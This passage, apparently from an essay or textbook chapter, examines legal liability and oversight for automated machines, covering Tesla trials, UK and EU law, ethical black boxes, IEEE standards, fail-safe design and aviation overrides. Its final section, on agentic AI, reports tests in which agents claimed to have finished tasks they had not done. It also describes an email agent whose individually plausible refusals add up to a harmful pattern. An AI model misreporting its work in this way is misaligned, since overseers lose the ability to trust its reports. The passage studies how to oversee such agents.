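Jury trials over Tesla crashes are rare because judges dismiss many of the lawsuits and the company settles others (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's two wins and one loss are therefore very weak evidence of how often it is at fault, or even of how often it would lose if every case went to trial.

Whether a case reaches a jury depends largely on what each side expects. Suppose Tesla had thought that the Florida trial would end either in a complete win or in a loss of 243 million dollars. Leaving aside legal costs and publicity, rejecting the offer of 60 million made financial sense only if the chance of losing was below

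60 / 243 = 0.25

So the rejection suggests that Tesla was confident, or that it expected a smaller award if it lost. It is not evidence that the company was innocent, because a culpable company may go to trial if it expects the driver to take the blame. A settlement is not an admission of guilt either, since a blameless company may settle to avoid publicity.

Trials are more useful as a source of facts and reasons. The Florida case brought out the record of strikeouts, which no survey or driving simulator could have supplied. It also established that a driver's confession need not end the case against a manufacturer, although the Eleventh Circuit may disagree. But as with Boeing, only the company has been ordered to pay, and no individual engineer or manager has had to answer for the design.

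### Three answers from legislators

Legislators can decide in advance who will be responsible. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026. Britain and the European Union have passed broader laws.

**The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024** creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge" for a person in position to drive while an authorised system drives the car. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives during that time, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and being fit to drive. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, must answer to regulators for the car's driving.

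The system may ask the user to take over, but it must allow enough time, and the car must cope safely if the user does not respond. Once that time runs out, the user loses the protection. This is much fairer than expecting Robyn to take control at a moment's notice, because it takes account of what a person can do. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

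An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay the victim first if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait while experts argue about the software.

But the protection from prosecution applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. McGee would not have qualified, because Autopilot required him to supervise it, and neither would the safety driver in the Uber crash. The Act divides responsibility clearly when control passes completely from one party to the other, but when a person and a controller share the driving, the person keeps all the legal duties of a driver.

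**The EU's AI Act** starts from the operator's ability to intervene. Providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too much, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

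These duties come close to the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability. But they do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems altogether. Among the machines discussed so far, the Act is most likely to cover medical devices such as Anna's arm. It does not determine who compensates Ben for his broken nose.

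The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the developer of a defective controller can be liable even if it sold no hardware. The injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from its updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective.

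Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because somebody else contributed to the harm. If European courts had found the same defects in McGee's car, Tesla could have owed Benavides Leon's family and Angulo all of their compensation, not 33 per cent of it, and would then have had to pursue McGee for his share. Tesla would probably not have owed punitive damages. A victim who was also careless may receive less compensation. If Anna ignored her arm's errors all morning and it then injured both her and Ben, she might receive less than he would.

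The directive does not try to match payment to control, which is defensible because Ben needs treatment whoever moved the arm, and a company can spread the cost across its customers. But a company that pays in full does not necessarily deserve all the blame.

The UK Act matches responsibility to control most closely, but only while the system does all the driving. Florida's percentages can reflect a mixture of human and machine control, though the jury was dividing fault, not control. McGee could have braked at any moment in those 11 seconds, and the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for decisions its engineers had made long before he dropped his phone.

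## Transparency, override and fail-safe design

George McGee could have stopped his Tesla because pressing the brake pedal overrode the software. The car also recorded his 23 strikeouts, which is how the jury learned about them. Long before any accident, engineers decide what a machine shows its operator, what it records, what it does when a part fails and who can override it.

### Three arguments for transparency

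To control the machine, an operator needs a display of the controller's present state and next move that is simple enough to read at a glance. A driver who shares the steering with software, for example, has to know whether the software is on, what it has detected and where it is about to steer.

Investigators trying to establish what happened have time and technical training, so a detailed log suits them better than a simple display. The log should record what the operator could see as well as what the machine did, because an operator's blame depends partly on what they could have known.

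People injured by a machine are owed an explanation. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh bases this duty on the relation between those who act and those affected by their actions. The people affected can demand reasons, and whoever uses the technology should be able to give them. Unlike the other two arguments, this one holds even if the explanation never prevents an accident.

Anna's robotic arm broke Ben's nose, and a file of decoder outputs is of little use to him. He needs to be told in ordinary words that the decoder probably mistook an imagined movement for an intended one, that the company knew this could happen, and why it let the arm move so fast near people. The arm's software cannot explain the choice of speed, because people made that decision.

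*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that an injured person still has a right to an answer when nobody can reconstruct what the software did. Whoever must answer can justify their conduct, offer an excuse, deny that the machine caused the harm or, failing all of these, apologise. This duty can therefore be met even with a neural network that no one fully understands. But an apology is a poor substitute if the company could have kept a useful log and chose not to.

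### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for one. The box stores sensor readings, commands to the motors, the positions they reached and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

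Every box must also contain the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. This is a simple way to trace a machine's actions back to a human being, which meaningful human control requires. The draft is much less strict about recording what the robot does. The fields for motor commands, positions and decisions are all optional, presumably because robots differ, so a log containing little more than the time could comply.

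What a log leaves out can matter a great deal. Take the wheelchair that turned left while its user pushed right. Suppose its log shows the user's input, h = +2, and the command to the motors, u = −1.5, but neither the controller's input c nor its authority a. Rearranging the blending formula gives

c = 2 − 3.5 / a

The software had computed a turn of −3 if a was 0.7, or a much sharper turn of −5 if a was 0.5. An investigator could not tell from this log whether the software had too much authority or had badly misjudged the turn, and different engineers may have been responsible for each problem.

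*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible if the robot follows explicit rules. With a neural network, an investigator may have a complete record of its internal numbers and still not find a reason that a person can follow.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a black box recorder on a staged accident in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of whom, "Paul", wore a powered frame that helped his arms lift boxes. Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell and accused Paul of pushing him with the machine's strength. Later, Paul was lifting boxes alone when one fell on his face. He said the frame had stopped him from raising his hands. Two volunteer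 investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and read the log.

They were highly confident that the box fell because the frame had lost power, since every value in the log dropped to zero at that moment. They could not determine what had happened in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, which counted in Paul's favour, but an unplanned fault had left it without data from the muscle sensors. It also held only one reading per second, and a quick shove can begin and end between two readings.

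The staged accident shows that a recorder can settle one question and be no help with another on the same day. It is only one case, and a sudden loss of power is easy to spot, so it cannot show how often black boxes explain real accidents.

### IEEE 7001

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or IEEE, writes technical standards. It published its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE (2021), as IEEE 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which defines levels of transparency for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For robots, the levels for two of these groups are roughly as follows:

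| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
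| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if … ?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

These levels improve on a general promise to be transparent, because an assessor can check whether a machine has each feature. But a machine complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a car with a good manual and no recorder would qualify. Winfield and colleagues accept that calling such a system "compliant" would mislead people, and they want manufacturers to state the level for every group.

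The levels fit some of the arguments for transparency better than others. A driver most needs to see what the machine is about to do, but none of the user levels requires a display of this. If the machine swerves, an answer to "why did you just do that?" comes too late to warn the driver. The investigators' levels do not mention what the machine showed its operator. The bystander levels start with the machine identifying itself as a machine and add warnings and information about the data it collects. An injured bystander like Ben would probably have to get an explanation through a lawyer.

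### Ways to fail safely

Redundant sensors let a controller compare readings and reject one that disagrees with the rest. With three sensors, the controller usually uses the two that agree, on the assumption that sensors rarely fail together. If each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on about three flights in a million. But if ice also disables two at once on one flight in 10,000, the controller loses its reliable majority more than 30 times as often.

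In 2008 an Airbus A320 on a test flight crashed near Perpignan, France, after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in place. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* that the two frozen sensors outvoted the working one. The crew was deliberately flying slowly to test the stall protection, which did not activate.

Two sensors can reveal a disagreement without showing which is right. Switching the function off when they disagree, as the redesigned MCAS does, is a good response only if the aircraft flies well enough without it. The software that manages the sensors can also be wrong. On a Boeing 777 in 2005, one acceleration sensor failed, the software resumed using another that had failed earlier, and the aircraft pitched up to nearly 20 degrees.

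*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing a complicated AI component with a simpler, independent monitor, which switches the machine to a safe state if the component's output leaves a permitted range. Engineers can verify the monitor much more easily than the component, but they have to define the permitted range in advance. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the command to continue straight looks normal and will pass any check that examines only the command.

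**Limits on the controller's authority** reduce the harm a bad command can do, but a designer who sets one assumes that the controller will never need more authority than the limit allows. In 2008, false spikes in one sensor's data made an Airbus A330's flight control system pitch the aircraft down sharply, twice, while cruising near Learmonth in Australia. A weaker protection function would have made the dives gentler but would also have been less able to prevent a real stall.

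**A handover with enough time** still depends on the operator being ready to take over, and the experiments on operators give plenty of reason to doubt that. The controller can make matters worse by waiting too long to alert the operator. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its authority and then disconnected, and the aircraft fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet before the crew regained control. An alert when the autopilot had used half of its authority would have made their job much easier.

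The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) makes the designer's burden depend on what the pilot can do. "Supervised" automation needs a pilot who watches it and can take over the task. "Alternative" automation needs no watching while it runs, but the pilot does the task in conditions the automation cannot handle. "Autonomous" automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task, so it must cope with every possible condition. This division is sensible, but it is very hard to prove that a system meets the last requirement, because the FAA also says that pilots deal with situations designers did not anticipate, and nobody can write a complete test for those.

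**An automatic safe stop** suits cars. The software brings the car to a "minimal-risk condition", such as standing at the side of the road. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the manoeuvre might itself cause a collision if other road users behave unexpectedly. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is in great danger even though it has followed its fail-safe program.

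A designer who relies on manual override assumes that the operator will notice the controller's errors and use the override mostly when the controller is wrong. The longest-running debate about this is in aviation.

### When stopping is dangerous

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes fail-safe behaviour from fault tolerance. A fail-safe system may end the hazardous operation when something goes wrong, while a fault-tolerant system keeps working despite the fault. Shutting down an experiment delays physicists' work, but shutting down an airliner's flight controls in flight could kill everyone on board.

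A car can usually stop within seconds, so its designers can rely heavily on fail-safe behaviour. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may take hours, so its designers need spare computers, spare sensors and simpler backup modes. But Niedermeier and Lambregts point out that the aircraft tends to handle differently in each backup mode, so pilots must master more ways of flying it, and they encounter the rarely used ones when something has already gone wrong. Both the Perpignan crew and the crew of Air France 447 lost control in a backup mode.

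Switching off can be the wrong response on the ground too. In the staged warehouse accident, the frame froze when it lost power, and the volunteer playing the paramedic could not move Paul's arm. The investigators recommended a mechanism to stop the frame from freezing under load when the power fails. But a frame that went limp might drop the box on its wearer. Lowering the arm slowly would be better, but requires a spring, a brake or some reserve power.

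The oversight measures in the EU's AI Act include a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts a system "in a safe state". Before fitting the button, a designer has to make sure that such a state exists and that the machine can reach it from whatever it is doing.

### IEEE 7009

In 2017 IEEE approved a project to write a standard for fail-safe design. According to the project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), systems that keep running after a malfunction can harm users and society, and developers needed clear technical criteria for ending failed operations safely. The standard was to include procedures for grading a system's ability to fail safely on a scale from weak to strong. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* lists sources of failure to address, including environmental stress, the system's poor models of its environment,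 and worn components.

IEEE (2024) published the result as IEEE 7009 in July 2024. Its summary refers to methods and tools for developing fail-safe mechanisms but no longer mentions the scale. If the scale has been dropped, that would be a loss, because a buyer or regulator could have used it to compare products. In November 2024 IEEE approved work on an extension about intervening when a system behaves abnormally.

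In *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, Wallace, who chairs the working group, describes the literature it collected. Of 505 sources, 365 are systematic syntheses of research and 70, or 14 per cent, are empirical studies. Wallace warns that a source's inclusion on the list does not show that it influenced the standard. The list also cannot show that machines built to the standard fail more safely than others; that would require a comparison of their accident records.

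### Should pilots be able to exceed the limits?

Airbus and Boeing both put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but they give pilots different amounts of authority. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the computer prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking it too steeply or pulling more than 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity). Boeing's 777 uses soft limits. As the pilot approaches one, warnings come on and the controls get heavier, but the pilot can exceed the limit by applying enough force. A protected switch also gives the pilot direct control.

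Evans reports a debate between Ron Rogers, who flew the A320 and worked for a pilots' union, and John Lauber, who headed an Airbus safety office. Rogers wanted an override because designers build the structure to withstand about 50% more force than the limit allows, and a pilot about to hit a mountain might need that margin. The crew of the China Airlines 747 pulled about 5 g in their dive. This tore off large parts of the tail, but they landed safely in San Francisco.

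Lauber replied that an Airbus would not have got into that dive, because its computer would have given up altitude to keep its speed. He also said that a pilot facing a mountain can pull the stick fully back, and the computer will get close to the best possible climb. Rogers suggested a button that added half a g with each press, but Lauber thought this could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one. Airlines would have to train pilots to use the button, and they had no data to base the training on.

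Lauber's argument is strong for emergencies the designers foresaw, but he conceded that there are probably some they did not. The 747 case does not settle the matter, because it involved only one aircraft, which survived 5 g with serious damage, and there is no way to test how an Airbus would have fared on the same flight.

Accident figures support limits in general better than they support hard limits in particular. Airbus reports in *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 per cent in the latest generations of aircraft with flight envelope protection. This is a manufacturer's figure, and newer aircraft have other improvements too. The 27 stall accidents that Niedermeier and Lambregts cite from between 1993 and 2008 killed 848 people, and none involved an aircraft with computerised controls.

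How impressive that is depends on how much those aircraft flew. If they made 20 per cent of flights and were no safer than the rest, the chance that all 27 accidents would involve other aircraft is

0.8²⁷ = 0.002

If they made only 10 per cent of flights, the chance is about 0.06, and the evidence is much weaker. Both comparisons put the 777 in the protected group, so neither shows whether hard limits work better than soft ones.

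### The override trade-off

An override protects people from the controller's errors and exposes them to the operator's. Imagine 10,000 flights on which a pilot reaches one of the computer's limits. The figures that follow are invented, and every uncorrected error causes a crash. Let c be the fraction of cases in which the limit is wrong, because of a bad sensor or an emergency that nobody planned for. Let s be the fraction of those cases in which a pilot with an override would save the aircraft, and let m be the fraction of the other cases in which the pilot would override the computer by mistake. Then

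crashes with a hard limit = 10,000 × c

crashes with an override = 10,000 × [c × (1 − s) + (1 − c) × m]

If pilots correct half of the computer's errors (s = 0.5), the results are:

| Limit is wrong (c) | Pilot wrongly overrides (m) | Crashes with a hard limit | Crashes with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 100 | 50 + 20 = 70 |

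The override is better when c × s is greater than (1 − c) × m. In the first row, the pilots are wrong only twice in 1,000 cases, but the override still more than doubles the number of crashes. This is because the computer is right so often that the pilots have many more chances to overrule it wrongly than to correct it. With better pilots or a worse computer, the override reduces the number of crashes.

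Soft limits are meant to reduce m without reducing s too much. Suppose the heavier controls cut wrongful overrides in the first row from 0.2 to 0.03 per cent, but cut successful rescues from 50 to 40 per cent. There would be 6 + 3 = 9 crashes, slightly fewer than with a hard limit.

A designer could also give the operator more authority only when the controller is probably wrong. Airbus does something like this. Its protections survive any single failure, but some or all can be lost after several. This helps when the computer can detect bad data. It did not help at Learmonth, where the computer failed to reject false spikes in the data. On Air France 447, the pilots gained the authority to stall the aircraft when they were most confused.

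The better choice may well differ between machines. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators, while most drivers never practise overriding anything, so m is probably higher for drivers. The accelerator press in the Texas crash may illustrate this. But c is probably higher for cars too, because they meet far more situations that their designers did not expect. Both rates have to be measured for each machine, since they cannot be obtained from accident reports.

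### When information and overrides do harm

More information can make an operator perform worse. Niedermeier and Lambregts say that the many warnings on Air France 447 confused its crew. At Perpignan, the display told the pilots that they now had to adjust the stabiliser by hand, and the trim wheels beside them showed how far it had moved, but they never adjusted it. The French investigators thought that the pilots' habit of having the computer adjust it had made the switch to manual adjustment difficult.

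These cases are a reason to choose displayed information carefully rather than simply remove it, since the Perpignan pilots would probably have done no better without the message. On the A380, Airbus put the stabiliser's position just below the pilot's main flight display. The FAA now recommends fewer modes and settings, but warns that simplicity should not hide what the system is doing. Information left off the display can go into the log, where it won't distract the pilots.

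An explanation can also make people trust a machine too much. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model's results made people overconfident in the model. The people drafting IEEE 7001 disagreed about whether a machine should interpret its own behaviour, since the interpretation could be biased or wrong. An explanation is therefore more useful if it includes how uncertain the machine's output is and what the machine cannot detect. Designers should test explanations by showing people correct and incorrect outputs and counting how many of each they accept. An explanation that makes people accept more of both has increased their trust without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

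Disclosure has other drawbacks. A robot that explains why it comforted a child may reveal private facts about the child, and details that help an investigator may also help a hacker. These are good reasons to restrict who can read a log, rather than to go without one.

The objection to an unusable override is more serious, because it concerns blame as well as safety. In the first row of the table, suppose pilots could use the override in time in only one case in 20. Of the ten crashes that the computer's errors cause, the override would prevent 0.5 on average. In the other 9.5, it might only turn the pilot into a moral crumple zone.

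American rules make this more likely. In *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, published in Aerospace America, the engineer Amy Pritchett explains that a pilot can delegate authority to automation but remains legally responsible for the flight. Rogers argued that pilots should have an override because they are ultimately responsible. That is fair if they can use the override, but if they cannot, it is fairer to reduce their responsibility.

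*Crisis Governance at the Joints* similarly argues that transparency rules may only demonstrate control on paper, while operators keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt the machine. A company can answer this complaint by running an unannounced trial, as any designer should before relying on operators to catch faults. If operators rarely use the override in time, the company should treat the machine as having no override.

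### Oversight set in advance

Some AI agents act too often for anyone to approve each action. In the main example of *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a research-group leader has an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour. Checking every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but she could miss what matters to her if she reviewed only the overall pattern.

The paper proposes that she write an agenda before the agent starts. The agenda sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The agenda is like the commander's orders to the uncrewed vehicle that carried a casualty to hospital, except that she keeps revising it as she learns.

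Suppose the agent declines meetings for reasons that each look sensible, but most of the meetings it declines over a week are with students who need supervision. A stop button would not help, because no single refusal looks wrong. If the leader never wrote down that students matter, or never read the records, she is at fault. If her agenda was reasonable and the software failed to follow it, the provider is responsible.

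The proposal concedes that written agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing anything. It also requires considerable effort from busy people. Inspections depend on accurate records, and the paper cites tests in which agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed that they had not. An inspector therefore needs a record that does not depend on the agent's own account, which is a good reason to copy the one-way data flow of the ethical black box.

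The paper says people should postpone high-risk uses of such agents if current technology cannot meet these requirements. A company that sold an agent nobody could properly inspect could not then defend itself by pointing to the user's written instructions.
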